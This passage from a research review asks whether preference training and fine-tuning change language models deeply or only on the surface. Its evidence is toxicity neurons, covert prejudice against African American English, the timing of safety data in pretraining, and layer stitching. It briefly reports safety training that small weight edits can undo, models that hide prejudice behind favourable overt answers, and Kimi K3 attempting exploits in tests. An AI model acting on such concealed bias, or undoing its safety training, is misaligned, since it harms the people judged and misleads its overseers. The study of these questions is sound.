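- **Away from toxicity, positive activation:** the activation rises, so the neuron pushes harder against toxicity.
- **Away from toxicity, negative activation:** the activation moves up towards zero, so the neuron no longer cancels as much of the push against toxicity.

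The explanation based on toxic neurons covers only the first group. That group made up 7 percent of the neurons that moved the model away from toxicity in GPT-2 medium, and 25 to 30 percent in the larger models. Only 52 to 58 percent of all neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more, so the improvement was the net result of large opposing effects.

Yang and colleagues then set all four groups to their post-DPO activations. They also tried an edit that needs no training and no information from the trained model. It shifts the activations of the 55 percent of neurons whose value vectors are most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, in either direction, by 1 percent each in the direction that lowers toxicity. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, which aren't comparable with those from the 2024 GPT-2 experiment because that experiment used a different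 classifier.

| Change to the model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Post-DPO activations, 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Post-DPO activations, all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| 1 percent edit, no training | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

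Setting the four groups of neurons to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in two models, and nearly as much in the other two. This is partly because the researchers selected only neurons that moved away from toxicity, while DPO also moved some towards it. The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers split it into three directions in GPT-2 medium, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

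The 1 percent edit matched or beat DPO in all four models, but it lowered quality somewhat. One measure of quality was how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared with the original text. Llama scored 0.225 before either change, 0.221 after DPO and 0.196 with the edit.

The edit also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its depth. If changing activations by 1 percent can halve a model's toxicity, then small changes in the weights can alter its behaviour just as much. The near-identical weights before and after DPO are therefore weak evidence that the training barely changed the model, although many people take them as a sign of this.

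### Does a surviving vector show a surviving disposition?

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic abilities without removing them. As evidence, they showed that a small alteration to the trained model restored its original level of toxicity. Yang and colleagues similarly described the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and warned that small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them. They inferred this from the way DPO spreads small changes across the model.

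All this is good evidence that the ability to write toxic text survived, but much weaker evidence about the disposition to write it. That disposition depends on how often inputs activate the toxic vectors, which in turn depends on the key vectors and every layer before them. In the two-neuron example, the chance of an insult in reply to the first prompt falls from 95 to 12 percent even though neuron A's value vector never changes.

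If toxicity returns after someone alters the model, that doesn't show whether a toxic disposition survived the training either, because the alteration may only have reactivated an unused ability. A surviving disposition would produce toxic text in ordinary use, on prompts that nobody had designed to defeat the training.

Some of the disposition survived. The trained GPT-2 still scored 0.208 for toxicity, and the swear word still ranked third in both examples. But training weakened the tendency rather than leaving it intact and hidden.

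How much the easy reversal matters depends on who can change the model's weights. If only the company running the model can change them, what matters is how the model behaves on the prompts it receives. If the weights are public, other people will alter them, and a correction they can easily undo offers little protection. The same training could therefore be deep enough for a model with private weights but too shallow for one with public weights.

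The best evidence that DPO changed more than the wording is that training on English also reduced toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models on the same 24,576 English preference pairs. They then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For the small model mGPT, that share fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent. The drop was proportionally smaller for Llama3-8B, from 64.2 to 20.1 percent, perhaps because the researchers trained less than 2 percent of the larger models' parameters. If DPO had only taught the models to avoid English swear words, it would not have made their Chinese or Spanish less toxic.

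The transfer seems to work through neurons that the languages share. In mGPT, the researchers identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic English prompts and whose value vectors point towards toxicity. The same neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many other languages, and their activations fell in every language after English-only DPO. Manually lowering the activations of all 36 cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

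This is compatible with the finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because the two experiments measured different things. Pushing the neurons down by hand shows how large an effect they can have, while setting them to their post-DPO values shows how much of DPO's effect came through them.

The transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages least represented in mGPT's pretraining data. Li, Yong and Bach also note that earlier studies found little transfer between languages when developers trained models to refuse malicious requests, so the result may not extend to other kinds of safety training.

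If DPO had left the model's internal processing unchanged, a probe should detect toxicity as well after training as before. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, where DPO cut the share of toxic replies from 23 to 11 percent. After DPO, probes trained beforehand scored an AUROC of 0.866, and new probes trained on the model after DPO scored 0.770. Toxicity had become harder to detect, which suggests that the internal processing had changed, but the probes still performed well above chance. These figures come from a single, noisy training run. For example, the new probes oddly did worse than the old ones.

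The result also depended on how the researchers chose the preference pairs. When they ranked replies with ten probes instead of a text classifier, toxicity fell less, to 15 percent, but new probes could still detect it almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992). How much of the old signal survives DPO may therefore depend on the details of the training.

Preference training against toxicity is a partial counterexample to the claim that late correction can only be superficial. After training, the model wrote less toxic text with no corrector present, including in languages that the training never covered. However, it kept the ability to write toxic text and part of its tendency to do so. The classifiers also can't fully distinguish a change of wording from a change of attitude, as shown by the insult that survived as "full of it".

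### Trying to remove toxicity more thoroughly

*RealToxicityPrompts* raised the question of whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text it saw in pretraining. Further training on non-toxic text made the models' unprompted text less toxic, but prompts could still draw out toxic text.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Projecting Out the Malice* that deleting the toxic value vectors DPO leaves behind does very little to reduce toxicity. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and by 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. Other neurons can replace them, because a vector that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive may promote swear words when its activation is negative. The survival of the toxic vectors after DPO therefore matters less than it first appeared, since the model could still write toxic text without them.

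Another approach is to remove a whole set of directions. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, fed a model pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and extracted the main directions in which they differed. They then edited the weights at each layer so that its neurons could no longer write in those directions:

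*W*_new = (*I* − *P*_toxic) *W*_old

*W* is the matrix of value vectors, *I* leaves a vector unchanged, and *P*_toxic picks out the part that lies in the toxic directions. The edit subtracts that part from each value vector. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the edit resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed, so training a model and editing it are less distinct than they seem.

Duan and colleagues improved on this by pooling the most toxic directions from all layers and removing the same set from every layer. On Qwen3-8B, their edit lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253, while DPO lowered it to 0.392. The edit also beat DPO on the three other models for which they give full results. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect on toxicity. The edit made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, most clearly Gemma2-9B.

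Even this edit doesn't remove the model's ability to write toxic text, since a score of 0.253 means it still produces a good deal of it. The score is also weak evidence of how deep a correction goes, because in the same comparison a method that has the model examine its own output reached 0.243 on Qwen3-8B without changing the weights. The researchers ranked directions by how many words from a list of swear words each one promoted, so the edit may do less against hostility in polite language.

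Unlearning methods train a model to lose something it has learned. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) first tried a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, which reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent. They then trained separate toxicity probes at nine layers and adjusted the weights so that the activations for toxic sentences no longer pointed along any of the nine probe directions. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 percent across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Applying this method to only one or two layers had almost no effect in the one model where they tested it. They did not test whether the toxicity returns after further training, as dangerous knowledge often has after unlearning.

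The two studies from 2026 differ on where toxicity is represented. Duan and colleagues found that a direction from a middle layer also produced toxic words when they added it to early and late layers, and concluded that the layers share a set of toxic directions. Atil and colleagues found that the probe directions from most pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Both may be right if the shared set contains several directions and different layers rely on different ones.

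Complete removal may not be desirable anyway. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering toxic text out of pretraining makes a model less able to write such text but also less able to recognise it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to the pretraining data of small Olmo models, up to a quarter of the total. The more they added, the more toxic the models were without steering. But probes also detected toxicity more accurately in these models, and steering them away from toxic text worked better, up to a point. Steered models pretrained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than steered models pretrained with none.

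## Human feedback and prejudice against African American English

The toxicity studies looked for what survived training mainly in weights and activations, while research on dialect tests behaviour. It examines whether a model that speaks well of Black people still judges them harshly when the only sign of their race is that they write in African American English. If it does, a disposition has survived training that questions about race would not reveal.

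African American English (AAE), which some studies call African American Vernacular English, is a dialect with its own grammar, including an unchanging "be" for habitual actions. Researchers compare it with Standard American English (SAE).

### Matched-guise probing

Linguists have used the matched-guise test since 1960. Listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and then judge the speakers. Because the content is the same, a difference in judgement reflects an attitude towards the people who talk that way.

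In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into SAE. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", with no mention of race, and recorded the probability the model gave each adjective on a list as the next word.

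The score for an adjective *x* is an average over *n* pairs of tweets:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *p*(*x* | AAE tweet *i*) / *p*(*x* | SAE tweet *i*) ]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with AAE, and a negative score means that it links the adjective more with SAE. Suppose there are only two pairs of tweets, with invented figures. In the first, the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.006 after the AAE tweet and 0.004 after the SAE tweet, so the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405. In the second, the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.75 and its logarithm is −0.288. The score is the average of the two logarithms, 0.059, which means that "lazy" is about 6 percent more likely after AAE. Common words get no advantage over rare ones, because the formula compares each word's probability after AAE only with the same word's probability after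 SAE.

Small changes in the prompt's wording can shift these probabilities, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several wordings. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real job applicants' posts differ in content as well as grammar, and got similar results.

### What the finished models did

The study covered twelve versions of five models that are now several generations old: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with RLHF. When the prompt named the race, GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt quoted AAE without naming a race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with a named race overt and those with the dialect alone covert. The covert ones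 were less favourable than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933.

Dialect also affected simulated decisions. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on one of the tweets, which had nothing to do with any crime. They convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in SAE. In another, the models had to sentence a defendant who had committed first-degree murder to life in prison or death. They chose death in 27.7 percent of cases for AAE and 22.8 percent for SAE.

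The jobs that the models linked least with AAE, such as professor and psychologist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, jobs more strongly linked with AAE tended to have lower prestige. But for GPT-3.5, the only model with human feedback that the researchers could analyze this way, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

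Larger models processed AAE better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice, so the prejudice was not simply confusion about unfamiliar text. A general bias against non-standard writing also did not explain the effect in tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They measured the stereotype's strength as the average *q* for the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of African Americans minus the average *q* for all other adjectives. They also averaged people's ratings of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

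| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt stereotype, favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Covert stereotype, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert stereotype, favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Of the four changes, only the two in overt prejudice were statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism that remains at a deeper level. Their result is now among the best-known evidence that late correction is superficial.

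The figures support a more limited claim, because each comparison uses only nine prompts per model and could easily have missed a moderate change in the covert scores. The paper also warns that models with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 is well within the range expected by chance. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were also finished commercial products, which may have differed in more than human feedback.

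### A controlled test

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues removed that last doubt by doing the training themselves in *Aligning to What?* (2025). They started from the base model Llama 3 8B and applied three kinds of preference training, using a public dataset of human judgements about which answers are more helpful and harmless. One was DPO. Another, ORPO, also trains directly on preference pairs, but without DPO's frozen copy of the starting model. The third, RLOO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

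The table gives the average *q* for unfavourable, neutral and favourable traits. A positive score indicates a link with AAE in the covert columns and with words such as "Black" and "African-American" in the overt columns. The last row shows Meta's assistant version of the same model, which went through far more post-training than the researchers could afford.

| Model | Covert: unfavourable | Covert: neutral | Covert: favourable | Overt: unfavourable | Overt: neutral | Overt: favourable |
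|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | −0.055 | −0.337 | −0.231 |
| with DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | −0.351 | −0.801 | −0.594 |
| with ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | −0.109 | −0.350 | 0.032 |
| with RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | −0.177 | −0.386 | −0.321 |
| Meta's Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | −0.165 | −0.358 | −0.343 |

Both before and after training, the model covertly linked the best and worst traits with AAE, and neutral traits with neither dialect in particular. All three training methods strengthened the link with the worst traits. Llama 3 was about 42 percent more likely to produce an unfavourable trait after AAE than after SAE, and the trained versions were 53 to 83 percent more likely to do so.

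Barnhart and colleagues found the overt associations easier to change than the covert ones. That is clearly true of DPO and slightly true of RLOO, but ORPO changed most of the covert scores more than the overt ones. The overt scores also did not consistently improve. DPO weakened the link between Black people and every kind of trait, including good ones. Only the ORPO version linked a named Black identity more strongly with favourable traits than with unfavourable ones. The experiment therefore confirms that covert prejudice is hard to change, but only ORPO produced anything like the earlier study's famous contrast, in which the overt stereotype became flattering while the covert one stayed the same.

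Extensive post-training did not improve the balance for speakers of AAE in Llama 3 Instruct, though the model looks like an exception because its covert score for unfavourable traits is less than half the base model's. Its score for favourable traits fell even further, so the difference between the two scores grew from 0.123 in the base model to 0.181 in the Instruct version. Post-training shifted nearly all traits towards SAE, and Barnhart and colleagues suspect that it replaced one set of biases with another.

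The experiment is limited evidence because two of its three training methods barely worked. To check the training, the researchers had two reward models score 1,000 answers from each version. DPO raised both scores. ORPO and RLOO left one score almost unchanged and slightly lowered the other, so they had hardly made the answers more helpful or harmless either. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and full training might have changed more.

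They also tested whether an earlier stage of post-training makes associations harder to change. Before applying DPO, they trained one copy of Llama 3 on 100,000 example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. DPO changed the overt trait scores by an average of −0.365 without fine-tuning, but by only −0.032 with it. For covert scores on matched tweets, the average change was 0.175 without fine-tuning and 0.053 with it. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. This would fit the idea that corrections lose force the later they come, but the two DPO runs also used different batch sizes and different algorithms for updating the weights, and either could account for some of the difference.

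### Newer models

More recent models still show prejudice against AAE. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 sentences in several varieties of English and asked what kind of tenant, neighbour or roommate the speaker would make. Unfavourable adjectives had an average *q* of 0.154 for AAE, meaning they were about 17 percent more likely after a sentence in AAE than after the same sentence in SAE. Favourable adjectives scored −0.117.

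These effects are small. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, the scores moved nearly as much in some settings. AAE also made some opposite traits more likely, raising the scores of both "dirty" and "clean" as descriptions of a roommate. This may also explain why Llama 3's scores linked both the best and worst traits to AAE. A high *q* for one nasty adjective is therefore weak evidence of prejudice, and the difference between unfavourable and favourable adjectives is a better measure. Abdullah and Orji included both base models and assistants but did not compare them, so their results show that the prejudice persists but not how post-training affected it.

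Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also found a split between explicit and implicit cues, in how models treat their users. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia. The user stated a race in some prompts and wrote the instruction in AAE in others. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was White. Writing in AAE raised the failure rate by only 0.6 points over plain standard English. Qwen never refused.

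The tone of the answers split in the same way. A classifier rated how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, compared with the Wikipedia original. Answers were slightly less negative for users who said they were Black and slightly more negative for users who wrote in AAE. Haq and Saldías read this as a sign that safety training responds to keywords. The differences are tiny, though, at 0.005 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a blunter answer is not always worse. When asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models mentioned vague "legal trouble" to the user who said he was Black, and a corruption conviction and prison to the user who wrote in dialect. Nearly 98 percent of Gemma's failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than refusals on principle. The study also used a single invented instruction to represent the whole dialect.

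### Naming the dialect, and training against the gap

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that the pattern so far, in which models behave better once a prompt makes the group explicit, depends on the task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated some tweets alone and others next to their translation, with or without a label naming the dialect.

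All three models rated tweets worse in AAE than in SAE, and the gap was generally wider when they rated the two versions side by side. In that setting, DeepSeek-V3's average sophistication rating was 2.52 for the SAE tweets and 1.57 for the AAE versions. Adding the labels widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. When the models rated tweets one at a time, however, the label made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased, which is the older pattern.

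These results therefore conflict with those of Hofmann and colleagues less than they seem to. Their overt prompts named a race, while these labels name a dialect, and a model may have learned not to disparage Black people without learning not to disparage a way of writing. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which could all describe the text as easily as its author. Still, a screening tool that ranks applicants against each other is much more like the side-by-side test than the single one.

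Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reduce the disparity directly. They used the score it had given each SAE tweet on its own as the correct answer for both versions, so any difference between dialects counted as an error. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the twelve traits and grew for several others, measured relative to how much the gap varied between tweets. The rough count is more reliable than a list of the traits that improved, because the paper's summary and results section differ on which ones did.

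The improvement carried over poorly to side-by-side ratings, which the training had not covered. There the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, although most of the changes were small. Llama also refused to rate about 40 percent of single tweets before the training and fewer than 6 percent afterwards, so the scores before and after may cover different tweets, which weakens the comparison. Kondapally and colleagues warn that training for equal scores may produce superficial alignment without reaching the source of the bias.

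### Too late, or aimed at something else?

Human feedback may have left the covert prejudice in place because it came too late, after pretraining had fixed the association, or because nobody aimed it at that association. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) pointed out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

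Lateness alone cannot explain why human feedback changed GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes far more than its covert ones, since the model presumably picked up both in pretraining. Someone who blames lateness could reply that the overt stereotypes didn't really change either. On this view, the model learned what to say when a prompt mentions race but kept the attitude, which the dialect test exposes.

That reply works only if both tests measure the same disposition. If a single attitude towards Black people drives both scores, then the lack of improvement on the covert test shows that the overt improvement was a surface correction. But a model may have one set of associations with the word "Black" and another with AAE grammar. In that case, human feedback could have deeply corrected the first set without changing the second. Hofmann and colleagues take both views, since they call covert prejudice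 a fundamentally different kind of bias but also describe human feedback as obscuring racism that persists underneath.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns about race in post-training applies only when it recognises a cue as racial. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share their pretraining. When the models had to match the words "black" and "white" with negative and other words, the base model showed bias against "black" in 64.1 percent of its answers and the aligned model in 91.4 percent, where chance would give about 50. When the prompts included racial names, the aligned model's figure was only 38.5 percent. The study attributes this to the aligned model reading the ambiguous words as colours, so that its training about race has no effect. If so, part of the 91.4 percent may be ordinary colour symbolism rather than prejudice.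 Either way, the model's caution depends on recognising that race is involved, which it may not do when the only cue is dialect.

The experiments on Llama 3 8B also fit the explanation that the training didn't address covert prejudice. Training a model to prefer harmless answers doesn't teach it how to complete a sentence about someone who has just been quoted. Barnhart and colleagues tried translating nearly 75,000 of the training examples into AAE, but those examples still didn't teach equal treatment, and the covert prejudice persisted. Human feedback may even make the prejudice worse. Haq and Saldías cite research which found that reward models often score standard English higher than African American varieties.

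The evidence better supports the explanation that the training had the wrong target, but that doesn't account for everything. If the target were the only problem, training directly against the disparity should have worked, but Kondapally and colleagues got a mixed result that mostly failed to carry over to comparisons. Their target may have been too narrow, since they trained only on single ratings. It is also possible that training at this stage tends to produce narrow changes whatever its target. These studies can't settle the matter because none gave a model the same examples of equal treatment at different stages of its training.

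## Earlier and later stages of training compared

If human feedback leaves a prejudice in place because it comes too late, the same training should change a model more deeply when it comes earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with safety data instead of dialect. They pretrained the same small model several times, varying when they introduced safety data.

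### Safety data at four points in pretraining

The model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The researchers made the safety data from harmful web pages. They used another language model to rewrite pages to keep the facts and explain why the behaviour was dangerous. They turned the most harmful pages into short conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In some versions, they also scattered a special "harm tag" token through harmful text so that the model learned to predict the tag there.

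The experiment introduced the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or not at all. Until that point, each model trained only on safe text. The experiment therefore compares earlier and later safety training, but not in models that had first learned from raw harmful pages.

The researchers tested each model straight after pretraining, by giving it the beginning of a harmful text to continue. They tested it again after post-training, which included examples of refusals, and once more after further training on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training of this kind often erodes a model's refusals, so the last test shows how well the model retains what it learned about safety.

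They also generated text in two ways. In ordinary sampling, the program picks each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half after which the model assigns the highest probability to the harm tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
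| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimised for each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Intervening earlier in training worked better only with SafeBeam, not with ordinary sampling, and even with SafeBeam it did not help against optimised attacks. These results contradict the simple idea that the earlier a correction comes, the deeper it goes.

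One result does support a weaker version of that idea. With ordinary sampling, the model that saw no safety data in pretraining was the least safe after pretraining, and it was still less safe than the 20 and 60 percent models after post-training taught all three to refuse. Safety lessons in pretraining therefore seem to add something that post-training does not. However, this model had also seen far less safety data in total.

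The amount of safety data also confounds the other comparisons. The model that started at 0 percent saw safety data throughout all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60 percent saw it only in the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must also matter. But the same pattern could appear if a moderate amount works better than a large one. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from repeated samples of each model's text, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

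### Why an early start might not be best

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety. Safety lessons taught too early might compete with this learning and leave the model with crude rules of thumb. Later lessons could attach to concepts the model has already formed, which would make the lessons harder to remove. SafeBeam, however, depends on an accurate link between the harm tag and harmful text, and an early start gives the model the most practice at that link.

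The researchers offer these ideas as hypotheses, and their results better support the one about SafeBeam. Probes on the final layer separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the safety data came from the start, especially when it included the tags. But there is little sign that early safety data interfered with basic learning. The model that received it from the start averaged 37.2 percent on seven general tests, the highest score, compared with 35.6 percent for the model that received it after 60 percent of the tokens.

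The probe results also show that a model's ability to distinguish harmful text internally is not enough to make its output safe. The model that did this best was not the safest with ordinary sampling, which does not use the tag to choose between continuations.

### Leaving out material on cyberattacks

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning something. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 with publicly downloadable weights. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the safeguards of its predecessor, Kimi K3, had not stopped that model from attempting to develop software exploits in British and American government tests.

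Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent of tasks. The released model solved 81 percent, and a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent. The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the rest may have come from general training in programming, since finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

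This removal came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, but before Kimi K3.1 Pro could learn more from the removed material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so there was no new pretraining. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), adds that Moonshot removed the material from the reinforcement learning tasks and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

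The hacking test measures an ability, while Sam and colleagues mainly measured a disposition to comply with harmful requests. Leaving material out of pretraining can limit what a model can do, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse. That may be why the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining.

### How far into a model post-training reaches

If post-training, a late stage of training, altered only the last steps before a model's output, it could hardly produce more than surface corrections. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock tested whether its effects are limited in this way, using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. Laubrock compared their answers with those of probes trained to make the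 same judgement from the models' activations.

The measure of success, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is a rescaled AUROC:

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUROC)

The function *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1. A negative value means the model leans more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias towards one answer can't produce a negative value, because it shifts the scores for all texts equally.

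The probes did well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 on the chat messages and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below zero. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their *d*′ by 0.34 on average. For example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but some base models did not use this information in their answers. The base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning it scored 4.54, the highest possible score. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already judged these statements perfectly.

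On the textbook summaries, the decline in Apertus and OLMo 2 also occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. This pattern fits the suggestion that fine-tuning hardens a model's biases.

### Stitching two versions of a model together

Laubrock used model stitching to find out which layers carried these changes. The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same structure and started from the same weights, so their layers fit together. A researcher can run a text through the first eight layers of one version, pass the activations to the remaining layers of the other, and check the answer. If fine-tuning had changed only the final steps of the computation, the hybrid would behave like the version that supplied its later layers.

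The table gives the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers. The authorship scores are for textbook summaries, and the scores for negated statements come from a smaller set on which the maximum was 4.15.

| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | Authorship | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
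| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

The first eight layers determined the result for authorship. Fine-tuning in those layers was enough to ruin the judgement, even when the other 24 came from the base model. The repair of negated statements depended on slightly higher layers. It survived when the first eight layers came from the base model, but the score fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. OLMo 2 gave similar results for both tasks.

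Stitching introduces its own distortions, since the hybrid that scored −0.50 did worse than either version it was made from. The method therefore shows which weights carry a difference, but not exactly where the model computes it. The authorship result held only partly on the chat messages, where early base layers undid the effect of fine-tuning but eight early fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce it.

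Laubrock therefore also exchanged activations between the two versions at selected parts of the prompt. At layer 16, exchanging the activations for the text left the authorship judgements unchanged, while exchanging those for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole difference. The fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models used the text to answer the question. But in OLMo 2, exchanging the activations for the negated statement alone transferred 82 percent of the repair at layer 12. Late training had changed how the model represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation without further training.

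### What 2,000 labelled examples can do

The opposite effects on the two tasks may reflect what the training data contained. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's, and found many requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge who wrote a text. The search can't show which examples caused a change, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

Every version of the experiment trained the base model of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations. Some versions added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news article. These judgements were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal texts are AI-written. The table gives the *d*′ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

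| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved judgements of news articles, and the improvement carried over to textbook summaries, which the training had not covered. But the same training reduced accuracy on chat messages to below chance.

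The fine-tuned model probably ranked the chats in the wrong order because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on news articles in the base model also ranked them in the wrong order. The fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The probes for the texts themselves had hardly changed. The training had therefore linked the model's answer to information that the base model already contained.

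After the training, the model judged new texts differently with no corrector present, some better and some worse, so its disposition had changed. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis could still cite this result because the training added little knowledge, but that doesn't make the correction superficial in the sense that matters here.

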